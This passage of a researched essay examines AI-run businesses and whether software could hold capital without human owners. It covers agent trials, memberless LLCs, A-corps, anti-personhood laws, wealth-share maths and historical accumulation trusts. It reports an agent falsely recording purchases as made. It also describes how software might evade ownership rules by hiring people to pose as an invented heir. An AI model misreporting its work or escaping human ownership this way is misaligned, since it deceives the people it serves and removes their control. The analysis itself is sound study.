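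In phase two, Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite its chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

The café's agent bought things the café couldn't use, including 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. After the change to GPT 5.5, the agent checked stock much more closely, but when Nextgov's columnist visited, most of the menu was unavailable. The agent had also arranged a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery without giving the driver a way into the building.

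Inference was the largest cost in Bottleneck's second trial. It came to nearly eight times what the agents spent from their accounts and exceeded the $2,100 they had started with. Cheaper models would help, and Qu and colleagues cite one system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, but a business with no revenue would still lose money. Almost every agent was asleep for most of the trial, which saved tokens but earned nothing, and one slept for over 40 hours in a row.

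### What the agents did well

The agents were much better at separate tasks than at running a whole business. In phase one of Project Vend, the model quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee had asked for. The café's agent turned the lease into a list of jobs ranked by urgency, advertised for baristas and interviewed applicants by phone. It sold one customer 300 coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection. Bottleneck Labs praised its first agent's programming, and one programmer who received a free check from the Qwen agent publicly called it useful.

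An Andon agent refused to place a forbidden order when a Fortune journalist tried to persuade it with a forged letter on hotel stationery. But when the same agent was ordering supplies for a conference, it lost track of several requests after dozens arrived at once. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

Memory over weeks was also a weak point. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the San Francisco shop and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

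Newer models may well fix some of these problems, and stronger ones have come out since these trials. But the results so far don't show a simple trend. Bottleneck's agents ran on much newer models than the vending machines of 2025 and sold nothing, though their job was harder because they had no established customers and only a few days to find some.

### What the sponsors paid for

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the San Francisco shop, then let the agent "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to a company quote in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Andon Labs also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone. When Luna recommended the dismissal, people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs also owns the shop, the agent told Sherwood News, so any profit would belong to the company.

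Two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would cost a small shop about $6,900 a month before payroll taxes. If the shop buys its goods at half their retail price, it must sell almost $14,000 of goods a month to cover those wages, and more to cover rent and inference. A business without a sponsor would also have to persuade a landlord to accept a tenant with no person or company behind it.

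The staff also supply judgement that doesn't appear in the accounts. One clerk in San Francisco said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. In phase two of Project Vend, an employee stopped the agents from signing a contract to fix the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another stopped them from hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

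Bottleneck Labs supplied its agents' computers and inference. If the extra $347.50 in the first trial was for inference, paying for it would have left the agent with $2.50, too little to pay its testers or cover another hour of work.

Outside these experiments, people have begun paying to sponsor automated businesses. A platform called Polsia charges $50 a month to run an online business with AI agents and takes 20 percent of the revenue. Its founder, Ben Cera, says in Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K* that Polsia reached annualised revenue of nearly $800,000 within two months of launching, but he doesn't give its costs. About 1,330 subscriptions would produce that much revenue even if none of the businesses made a sale.

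### Why a payment account isn't enough

The first Bottleneck agent had a bank account and a payment card made for AI agents, but it struggled to use either. It created a virtual card through the bank's software but couldn't get the security code, because that part of the bank's system was broken. When its login for the other card expired, it signed back in with the wrong email address, to an empty account. It then tried a direct bank transfer, but Bottleneck Labs hadn't given it the login details. In the end it emailed the testing company to ask how to pay.

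Better software could fix all of this. Cryptocurrency would also remove the need for a bank, since anyone who holds a wallet's secret key can spend from it without registering or proving who they are. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies fit together, consider agents' payments a promising use for cryptocurrency because fees are low and the system doesn't assume that a human owns every account. But they note that cryptocurrency has gained little ground in payments generally. Its supporters have shown that agents can pay this way, and still need to show with figures that it works better than the alternatives.

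Even a perfect wallet only lets software spend money it already has. The software still needs customers, and suppliers willing to deal with it. A cloud company can close the software's account even when the wallet is full. Some services require proof of identity as well as payment. The café's agent could apply for outdoor seating because that police website didn't require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. People may also keep control of everything around the wallet, as Bottleneck Labs did when it cancelled the invoices and shut down the agents' email.

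In phase two of Project Vend, the agent needed a person's approval to buy anything, because Anthropic had withheld a way to pay. The project's shops still came closer to profit than any of Bottleneck's agents did, though those agents had their own bank accounts. If Bottleneck's agents had also paid for their inference, their $300 would have lasted about two days on average.

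## Who owns capital that no person directs

Every business in those trials had an owner who could claim any profit. People often hand over an automated business's decisions, but they less often give up their right to its income. Giving up that right matters more for whether profits are paid out, because a person who holds it can usually find a way to demand the money.

### Three arrangements

A beneficial owner is the person entitled to the income from an asset, even if someone else holds the legal title. If an aunt holds shares in trust for her niece, the niece is the beneficial owner, although the company's register lists only the aunt.

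The data-centre company described earlier had $15 million left each year after its costs. Who gets that money depends on how the company is owned.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to do with the $15 million | Who is entitled to it | When people get a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person owns and directs | The owner | The owner | Whenever the owner wants one |
| A person owns, software decides | The software, unless the owner can overrule it | The owner | When the software's rules provide one or the owner steps in |
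| No person is entitled to the income | The software | Nobody | Only when the software's rules provide one |

Under the middle arrangement, an owner's power depends on how easily she can stop or overrule the software. An owner who can switch it off immediately has nearly as much power as one who runs the company herself, but one who needs the consent of hundreds of strangers to overrule it has almost none.

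Software can also pay people who have no right to the money. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) points out that whoever launches a company of the third kind could program it to send spare funds to the founder or anyone the founder chose. The recipients would be beneficial owners if they could sue when the payments stopped; otherwise, they would have no way to make the program keep paying.

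### Shareholders of last resort

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that people should always be the "stockholders of last resort", because people had to pay for the first company. If that company invests in a second, and the second invests in a third, tracing the shares back still leads to people. He wasn't certain, and added "is this right?" in brackets.

The reasoning works if every company has shareholders and no company owns shares in itself, directly or through other companies. But whoever paid for the first company may not own it now, because people can sell, give away or lose what they paid for.

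Gifts are the most familiar exception. A donor to a hospital charity pays for beds and keeps no claim on them. LoPucki notes that a nonprofit corporation may have neither shareholders nor members, in which case its directors choose their own successors. A purpose trust similarly holds property for an aim, such as the upkeep of a monument, instead of for a named person. Many legal systems restrict such trusts, and some limit how long a trust can accumulate income. Alexander's endowed charity for mathematics would be another example. A hospital charity has no beneficial owner, but its purpose still requires it to pay nurses and treat patients. A foundation whose purpose was to own more computers would have no patients, and with enough automation it might have no staff.

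Companies can also own one another. Suppose two data-centre companies each earn $15 million, and each holds 90 percent of the other's shares. People hold the remaining 10 percent of both. If the companies pay out everything they receive, the same dividends pass back and forth many times, but the whole $30 million eventually reaches people. If each company pays out only half of what it receives, its total dividend *D*, in millions, is

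*D* = ½ (15 + 0.9*D*)

which gives about 13.6. People get a tenth of that, or roughly $1.4 million from each company. Without the cross-holding they would have received $7.5 million from each. If the companies then bought the last 10 percent, the sellers would get one final payment, and no person would be entitled to anything afterwards.

Corporate law makes this difficult. Bayern (2019) explains in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that shares held in this circular way can't vote in an ordinary American corporation. The people with 10 percent would therefore have all the votes and could elect directors who paid out more. But the limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form, usually has no such rule.

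When an owner dies, their shares normally pass to heirs, who can then claim the income. Claiming it becomes difficult if the owner controlled the software through a secret key that nobody else has. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes a fictional family who have a death certificate, a will and a court order but no address at which to serve them. The heirs may legally own the earnings, but the software keeps trading and they can't collect the money.

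The paper's remedy is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent in time, registered people vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons. This resembles the old legal rule that ownerless property goes to the state. Hu and Fangting also show how software could defeat the standard by hiring people to pass the identity checks for an invented heir. The agent would then inherit itself while its register entry still showed a human owner.

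An owner might also never take money out. Someone with $100 million in automated data centres may prefer to let her investment grow, and while she does, the company reinvests its surplus just as it would if nobody owned it. But she still has a right to that surplus, so her daughter may want to spend it, and her creditors may try to seize the shares.

Alexander's argument therefore describes what usually happens, but it doesn't rule out the exceptions. Most of them begin when someone gives up a claim to money or fails to pass it on, which few savers would do deliberately. Cross-holdings deserve the most attention because the shareholders get a fair price for giving up their shares.

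### Companies with no members

Software can't own a bank account or sign a lease in its own name because the law treats it as property, but a company can do both. Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that existing American law lets software use a company's legal powers even if no person owns or controls the company.

An LLC's owners are its members, and they write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern's method, a founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers the computers and any rights in the software to the company, then resigns. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, but it has no member to claim its profits.

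The last step is the doubtful one. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects that New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so the company would stop being an LLC when its last member left. Bayern replies that a definition can't override the law's working provisions, and that a separate section of the same law describes situations in which an LLC survives without members. An LLC can therefore go without members for a time, but New York sets a default time limit for finding a new one, which looks more like a grace period than permission to continue forever. Virginia's law supports Bayern better because it has no such default limit and provides for an LLC that starts with no members.

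Bayern also describes two methods that don't depend on this argument. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and resigns from both. LoPucki doubts that a company can have no members but thinks this pairing would work.

The other method keeps the members but removes almost all their power. The founder recruits 1,000 scattered people for a small fee, under an operating agreement that requires the consent of 990 of them for any new decision. Twenty agree in advance to vote no on everything. The members formally own the company, but they could hardly ever agree to take a payout that the agreement didn't already provide. A court could dissolve a deadlocked company, though Bayern notes that courts rarely do.

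He considers leaving a single founder in place a weakness, because that person could normally rewrite the agreement and keep the company's gains. Keeping the founder is a useful safeguard for anyone who wants the money to reach a person.

Bayern thinks one willing state would be enough, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Bayern, Burri and colleagues have looked for similar legal routes in German, Swiss and British law. LoPucki says German law at least discourages the practice. Shareholders who knowingly let someone barred from being a director run the company can be liable to it for the damage.

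### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki, also a law professor, thinks Bayern is largely right about what the law allows and considers the result dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* extends the argument from LLCs to ordinary corporations, which Bayern had thought impossible because their directors must be human. But Delaware lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation replace the board with something else. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that replaces the board with an LLC as manager, and Delaware granted the charter.

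LoPucki then describes a parent corporation that issues no shares and owns all the shares of a subsidiary. Each manages the other, and the same software manages both. The charter is modest evidence for this, since a state office doesn't rule on who owns an entity when it accepts a filing. Some courts have held that founders can own a corporation that never issued shares. LoPucki would avoid those rulings by making the founder a company too, which would give up its claim and then dissolve.

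Bayern sees little new danger in this, because software can already do the same things through one willing human partner. LoPucki answers that a human partner has limits that software might lack. Police can arrest him, friends can shame him, and even a fairly wicked person would refuse to do some things. Software can also copy itself into new companies in several countries, so that closing one doesn't affect the rest. Neither writer emphasizes that a human partner can also spend the money, but this matters a great deal for whether profits are paid out.

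Bayern and LoPucki have also disagreed about whether legislatures could prevent companies that no person directs. Bayern once wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws. LoPucki thinks competition between governments prevents this, because many of them earn money by registering companies and lose customers when they add rules. Registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. Bayern (2019) later sounded closer to LoPucki, writing on an Oxford law blog that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent such companies.

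Authorities would also struggle to find them. LoPucki describes a test by the researcher J.C. Sharman, who bought a Nevada corporation whose incorporation papers didn't mention him. The corporation opened an account at one of the five largest American banks with only a scan of his driver's licence, which showed an old address. LoPucki doubted that a federal bill requiring companies to name their beneficial owners would pass, citing a forecast that gave an earlier version a 1 percent chance. Congress later passed such a law, but the US Treasury now exempts companies formed in the United States.

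LoPucki's article was too optimistic about the software. It reports a common view that programs as advanced as those that had beaten champions at Go and *Jeopardy!* could run profitable businesses. Most of the agents in the recent trials lost money, even though they were far more capable than those programs. If Bayern and LoPucki are right about the law, software has been legally able to control a company for years, and making a profit has been the harder part.

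A few states have also written laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, the kind of software-run body that inspired Alexander's automated fund. Wyoming lets a DAO that meets certain conditions operate as an LLC, and Tennessee lets one register. These laws allow software to govern a company. A DAO can still have members who vote and share its profits, so the laws don't by themselves take the income away from anyone. But Hu and Fangting point out that the software can keep running if the members lose interest.

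### A-corps

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a type of company that software would run but people would have to own.

It can be hard to assign blame for what AI agents do. In one hypothetical case, you let an agent speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the connection improves. Three months later the FBI comes to your door because your network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others deny responsibility, and nobody can tell which of them made the decision.

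If those agents had worked for an A-corp, every official action would have carried the company's digital certificate. The AI manager could give each copy a limited permission, such as authority to spend up to $100, and investigators could trace an action through the permissions to the company. An A-corp would have to disclose its human owners when it formed and publicly record any change. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually requiring registration for AI agents that take significant economic actions, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials.

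The owner would have limited liability, like a shareholder. If an A-corp with $500 in it did $1 million of damage, the owner would normally lose only the $500. Courts could make the owner pay more if they had left the A-corp badly underfunded, mixed its money with their own, or used it for fraud, and an owner who ordered the wrongdoing would get no protection. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to deter the software itself. They argue that an agent needs money and computing time to achieve almost anything, so the threat of losing the company's assets should make it more careful, whether or not it feels anything.

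For payout, an A-corp belongs to the middle arrangement, in which software decides but a known person is entitled to the income. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They treat this as a limitation, because an agent that expected it would have less reason to behave well. They suggest that a sensible owner might let a successful agent use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would then be choosing to forgo payout of those assets, and could reverse that choice.

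Critics might say that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment, the gradual loss of people's influence to AI systems, by helping software accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money out, and voters could bar them from critical industries or license them according to their record.

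The comparison is fair, and an A-corp with a named owner is easier to tax than a pair of LLCs that own each other. But the reply holds only if people still have enough political power to impose the taxes, which the critics doubt. LoPucki warned that profitable companies without human controllers could spend money on American elections, as other corporations do. Compulsory ownership also does not guarantee many owners, since one person could own every A-corp.

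### Laws that deny AI personhood

American states have been passing laws on whether AI can be a legal person, mostly for reasons unrelated to who gets its earnings. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI. A Washington bill, which followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, would deny personhood to AI along with weather and atmospheric gases.

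The measures differ in how far they reach:

- **Tennessee** enacted a law in April 2026 under which the word "person" in the state code doesn't include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy, a service that tracks legislation.
- **Missouri** legislators proposed two bills for 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* would stop government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood, while the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would exclude AI from the definition of a person and declare it non-sentient, among other restrictions.
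- **Kentucky** has a proposal from September 2026, which James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, describes. It would confirm that AI isn't a person and can't serve as a shield from criminal liability.
- **Ohio** has a bill that covers property and company management as well as personhood.

In Bayern's method, the company is the legal person and the software only determines what the company does, so refusing to call software a person does little to stop it. Tennessee excludes software from its definition of a person but lets decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as legal entities, and the two rules don't conflict.

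As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further and would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. It would attribute any assets an AI system generates or manages to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. If that person were always a human being, the third arrangement would be impossible in Ohio.

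But one firm might develop the software, another deploy it and a third operate it, and the bill doesn't specify which of them would get the money. Under the bill, any entity with legal personhood also counts as a person, so a company formed in another state, with no human members, could claim to be the person responsible for the software that runs it.

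## How full reinvestment changes who holds wealth

A fund that no person can draw on keeps everything it earns, while people spend some of what they earn. If both get the same return, the fund grows faster, and its share of all wealth rises every year. In 1797 a London banker left a fortune to grow untouched. Projections of its future size worried Parliament so much that it changed the law, but the fortune hardly grew.

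### The wealth-share formula

Call the automated fund's wealth *A* and people's wealth *H*. If the fund grows at a yearly rate *a* and people's wealth grows at a rate *h*, then a year later the ratio between them is

(*A* ÷ *H*) × (1 + *a*) ÷ (1 + *h*)

Suppose the fund starts with 1 percent of all wealth, a ratio of 1 to 99. To own half, it needs a ratio of 1, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold. If the fund grows 8 percent a year and people's wealth grows 5 percent, that takes

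ln 99 ÷ ln(1.08 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 163 years

The fund takes 85 years to hold 10 percent of the wealth, 163 years to hold half, and 241 years to hold 90 percent.

| Return for both | What people spend | Growth of people's wealth | Years until the fund has half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1/36 of their year-end wealth | 5% | 163 |
| 8% | Half their returns | 4% | 122 |
| 30% | Half their returns | 15% | 37 |
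| 30% | 1/36 of their year-end wealth | 26.4% | 163 |
| 30% | Only their wages | 30% | Never |

A higher return shifts wealth to the fund faster only if it widens the gap between the fund's growth and other people's. If people spend half their returns, their wealth grows 4 percentage points a year more slowly than the fund when the return is 8 percent, and 15 points more slowly when it is 30 percent. If they instead spend a thirty-sixth of their wealth each year, they fall behind at the same slow rate at either return, and a yearly levy of a thirty-sixth of the fund would keep its share of wealth constant.

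People who live on their wages and reinvest all their returns keep up with the fund. If automation removed those wages, they would have to pay for food and rent out of their capital, which would then grow more slowly than the fund.

People can get richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks. At 5 percent a year, their wealth would grow about 2,800-fold in 163 years, so they could own only half of everything and still be far richer than before, unless the fund's purchases had pushed up the prices of what they wanted. Such a large figure is also a reason to doubt any calculation that assumes fixed growth rates for a century and a half.

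The fund's growth rate could also be much lower than its average return. A fund that gains 48 percent one year and loses 32 percent the next averages 8 percent, but it ends the two years less than 1 percent larger. A fund that puts every dollar back into chips has no reserve for a bad year. The software also has to earn a decent return, which most of the AI-run businesses in the recent trials did not.

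### Patience and accurate beliefs

Economists studied a similar contest between savers long before anyone proposed automated funds. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) worked out how much a nation should save. He also conjectured that if some people cared more about the future than others, society would eventually split into a thrifty class that had all it could want and an improvident class that lived at subsistence.

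More than fifty years later, Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In his model, households live forever, differ in patience and can't borrow against future wages. Once the economy settles, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

Suppose one household values next year's enjoyment at 96 percent of this year's, and another at 94 percent. The first wants to keep saving as long as capital returns more than about 4.2 percent (1 ÷ 0.96 − 1), while the second needs about 6.4 percent. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Once the return drops below 6.4 percent, the second household starts spending its capital while the first goes on saving. By the time the return settles at 4.2 percent, the second household has only its wages.

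Software that never spends anything on itself resembles an extremely patient household, except that the software would keep investing at any return above zero. The household stops adding to its capital once the return falls to 4.2 percent, and spends the income instead.

Becker's result depends on returns falling as capital accumulates. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, returns might stay high. At a steady 8 percent, both households would go on saving, and the less patient one would get richer even as its share of total wealth shrank toward zero. The result also assumes that each household's patience stays fixed. If people grow less patient as they get richer, several households can keep capital permanently. Real families also divide estates among children, some of whom save little. The proof describes where the economy settles but not how many years that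 would take.

Becker's households face no uncertainty. Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) considers people who disagree about the future and bet accordingly. It begins with complete markets, where people can trade in advance on every possible outcome. In these markets, only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who survives in the long run and whose consumption falls toward zero. Economists call this kind of process market selection, in which investors, firms or even machine designs that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, whatever their aims.

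In the simplest case, where each year's outcome is independent of the last, each trader has a score:

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

The discount factor is the 0.96 or 0.94 in the example above. Relative entropy measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the true odds, and it is zero when they match. A trader with a lower score than another eventually vanishes.

Suppose chip prices are equally likely to rise or fall each year. A person who knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95 scores about −0.05. Software with a discount factor of 0.97 is more patient, but if it believes that prices have a 70 percent chance of rising, it scores about −0.12. It keeps betting too heavily on a rise and in the long run loses nearly everything to the person. But software might well learn from its losses. Blume and Easley find that markets favour traders who update their beliefs correctly, provided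 they initially considered the truth possible.

These results can fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. For example, nobody today can insure against every law that might confiscate an automated fund's assets in 2050. Without such insurance, someone who wrongly fears a crash may save more and outlast a neighbour who judged the odds correctly. The 2006 proof also assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds, which fits poorly with an economy where machines multiply rapidly. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley showed that traders can meet the earlier conditions for survival and still fail to survive.

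### When automation can finance itself

Becker's households and Blume and Easley's traders compete for shares of an economy. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when a whole economy could go on automating without any savings from workers. In their model, human labour works alongside physical capital and "artificial labour", which does a person's work but which an owner can buy more of. Each source of income has its own saving rate. The breakaway surplus is

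*B* = savings from capital and artificial labour − required investment

The required investment is the minimum cost of maintaining existing equipment and software while automating more tasks at a given pace. The economy reaches breakaway when *B* is at least zero.

Suppose output is 100 and each of the three inputs earns a third of it. Owners save 30 percent of the 67 that goes to capital and artificial labour, or about 20. If automation requires an investment of 25, workers have to supply the other 5. If self-reinvesting software owned all the machines and paid nothing out, it could invest the whole 67, and the economy would be far past breakaway with the same technology.

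Breakaway lasts only if the surplus stays at or above zero as automation advances. Edhan and Hellman show that it can, even when further automation makes the economy less productive. Suppose the next round of automation cuts output from 100 to 98 but raises the share going to capital and artificial labour from 67 to 73 percent. Owners' savings rise from 20 to about 21.5, which covers up to 1.5 of extra investment. The economy would be funding more automation from less output, because income had shifted from workers to capital and artificial labour.

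In the model, more artificial labour raises workers' total pay if it is a poor enough substitute for them, and lowers it if it is a good one. The threshold is an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch between human and artificial labour, equal to 1 divided by physical capital's share of income. If that share is a third, the threshold is 3. Near full automation, total pay can shrink toward zero while average pay rises in the few jobs that still need a person. Investors who foresee the fall in total pay may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still worth using.

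The model isn't based on data, so it can't predict when breakaway would happen. It also assumes fixed saving rates, though owners might spend more as they got richer. Breakaway could happen even if people kept ownership. If people owned all the machines in the example and saved 40 percent of the income from them, they would have 27 to invest, more than the 25 required, and 40 left to spend.

### Peter Thellusson's will

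The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes the will of Peter Thellusson, who was among the richest merchant bankers in England when he died in 1797. He left his widow more than £2,000 a year and his children legacies, but he put the remaining £600,000 or so into a trust. Its trustees had to spend all the income on more land until his sons and all grandsons alive or conceived at his death had died, nine people in total. The eldest male descendant of each son would then take a third, so nobody alive in 1797 could ever receive any of the accumulated fund.

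His family sued within nine months. The lowest estimate in the court report was that the trust would exceed £19 million if it lasted 70 years and earned 5 percent. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal", but in 1799 he ruled it legal, and the House of Lords later agreed.

Loughborough then took a bill to Parliament to stop anyone from doing the same again. The Accumulations Act of 1800 allowed a trust to save up its income for only one of four periods:

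- the life of the person who set it up
- 21 years after that person's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or conceived at that death
- the childhood of whoever would otherwise have received the income.

Supporters of limits on accumulation wanted to protect the state as well as disinherited families. Official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* describe a fear that endless accumulation could threaten the power of the Crown.

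The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's own trust, which ran for 59 years. At 5 percent, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million in that time, but in 1859 the fund held little more than £500,000.

Poor returns explain much of the shortfall. Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, said in 1831 that the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, about 3.3 percent of £600,000. Even at that rate, full reinvestment would have produced just over £4 million. But by 1831 the yearly income had risen only to about £22,000, so very little of the money had gone into productive new land.

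Legal costs explain part of the missing £3.6 million. The litigation lasted about 60 years, generated more than 950 court orders and cost around £150,000. Even if the trust had paid all of that in its first year, the lost growth at 3.3 percent would account for only about £1 million of the shortfall. Bad management, other costs or falling land values presumably explain the rest. G. W. Keeton, who wrote a study of the will, blamed the family's "unflagging efforts" along with the legal profession.

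England has since abolished the limit on accumulation except for charitable trusts, according to the encyclopedia article *Thellusson v Woodford*, and Scotland has passed a law to abolish it that has no starting date yet. The old English rule didn't cover trusts set up by companies, so it would have done little to restrain software that acted through a company.

### Franklin's 200-year loans

According to *Divvying Up Ben* (DeLeon, 1993), a French mathematician mocked Benjamin Franklin's optimism with a story about a man who leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin thanked him for the idea. In 1789 he added a clause to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which the cities were to lend at 5 percent to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship.

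Vierling (1923) reprints the clause in *The Franklin Trust* and checks the arithmetic. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the remaining £31,000. He expected that remainder to grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century, when the city and state would share it.

| Fund | Forecast at about 5% | Actual | Share of forecast |
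|---|---|---|---|
| Thellusson, after 59 years | £10.7 million | About £0.5 million | 5% |
| Boston, after 100 years | $637,518 | About $383,000 | 60% |
| Philadelphia, after 100 years | $637,518 | About $115,000 | 18% |
| Boston, after 200 years | $19.8 million | Nearly $5 million | 25% |
| Philadelphia, after 200 years | $19.8 million | $2.26 million | 11% |

The table converts Franklin's forecasts at Vierling's exchange rate, and the 18 percent figure comes from Carosa's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017). Prices rose over the two centuries, so the funds' buying power grew less than these sums suggest.

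Vierling calculates that Boston's fund grew 4.46 percent a year in its first century. That was about half a percentage point below the forecast rate, and it left the fund 40 percent short of the forecast £131,000. Even if the fund had reached that sum, its share of Boston's wealth would have risen only if the rest of the city's wealth had grown less than 131-fold.

Franklin had assumed tradesmen would always want the loans, but factories replaced workshops and apprenticeships almost disappeared. By January 1840, Boston had about $26,600 of the money with an insurance company and only about $1,800 out on loan, according to the Independence Hall Association's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* (1999). Some borrowers also failed to repay. Defaults drained the funds in the mid-nineteenth century, according to TIME's *Ben's Bad Calculation*.

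Politics and law also harmed the funds. Philadelphia soon put its fund under a political committee, while Boston's stayed in private hands for longer, Carosa notes. In 1891 Franklin's heirs sued, which delayed the division of Boston's fund. The city received $329,300 in 1894, but Swett writes in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* that the money then stayed with the city treasurer for years, partly because nobody was sure who had authority to manage it. A 1958 state law, quoted in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), would have ended the state's part of the trust early and given the money to a foundation if the court agreed, but the trust lasted until 1991. Nealon (1993) reported in the Boston Globe that the state's highest court did not rule until December 1993, when it awarded the money to the city and state instead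 of a technical school named after Franklin.

Software could avoid some of these losses. It might collect debts more reliably than busy aldermen did, and a fund free to buy any asset wouldn't depend on a supply of apprentices. Heirs, courts and legislatures would be harder to avoid, and they have more reason to go after a fund as it grows. Three funds are also a small sample, and historians remember these three partly because their founders made extravagant plans.

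The historian Bruce Yenawine told DeLeon that Boston had minimised its risks and put most of the money into "a savings company for the rich", while Philadelphia lent to individuals, which he thought closer to Franklin's wishes. Yenawine (1995), *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, faults both cities for failing to keep the money on loan.

Boston ended with more than twice as much, but this doesn't show that a fund grows faster if it neglects the people it was meant to serve, because Philadelphia fell behind in the first century. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* reports that Philadelphia's fund held $172,350 in 1907 and gave $133,076 of it to a science museum. If nobody added or withdrew money after that, the remaining $39,274, much of it invested in mortgages for ordinary households, grew about 5 percent a year until 1990. Boston's remainder grew only about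 4 percent a year after that fund was divided in 1894.

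## Whether machines can be one another's customers

The growth calculations for an automated fund assumed it would earn a return, but a data centre earns a return only if somebody buys its computing. If automated businesses did most of the work and paid almost no wages, the people who now buy most of what the economy makes would have little money to spend. Many people conclude that profits would then collapse too, so an economy without human customers could not sustain itself.

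### No wages, no sales

In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026), the former US labour secretary Robert Reich writes that he has asked people who work in AI who will buy their products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and that they have no answer. Investors were already worried in February 2026, when *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (Axios, 2026) reported fears that consumer demand could dry up.

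*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why companies might replace their workers even if they foresee the lost sales. Suppose ten companies share a market, and each can replace a worker who costs 100 a year with software that costs 30. The worker spends her whole wage equally across the ten companies and can't find another job, so their combined sales fall by 100. The company that dismissed her saves 70 and loses 10 in sales, so it gains 60, while the other nine lose 90 between them.

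All ten companies face the same choice, so all ten dismiss their workers. Each saves 70 per job but loses 100 in sales, which leaves the owners worse off as well as the workers. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because a company that kept its workers would still lose sales because of the others' layoffs and wouldn't get the saving.

The result depends on how much spending disappears with each job. In the model,

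lost sales = wage × share of income spent on these products × share of the wage that nothing replaces

In the paper's illustrative figures, workers spend half their income on the companies' products and recover 30 percent of their lost wages, so each lost job reduces sales by only 35 percent of the worker's former wage. Some automation then raises the companies' combined profits. But if each further job is harder to automate than the last, companies in a very crowded market still automate twice as much as would maximize those profits.

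Owners could make up for lost sales by spending their profits. In this milder case, they would have to use half of what they saved to buy the companies' products. In the harsher case, even spending all of it would fall short, since the 70 saved is less than the 100 in lost sales.

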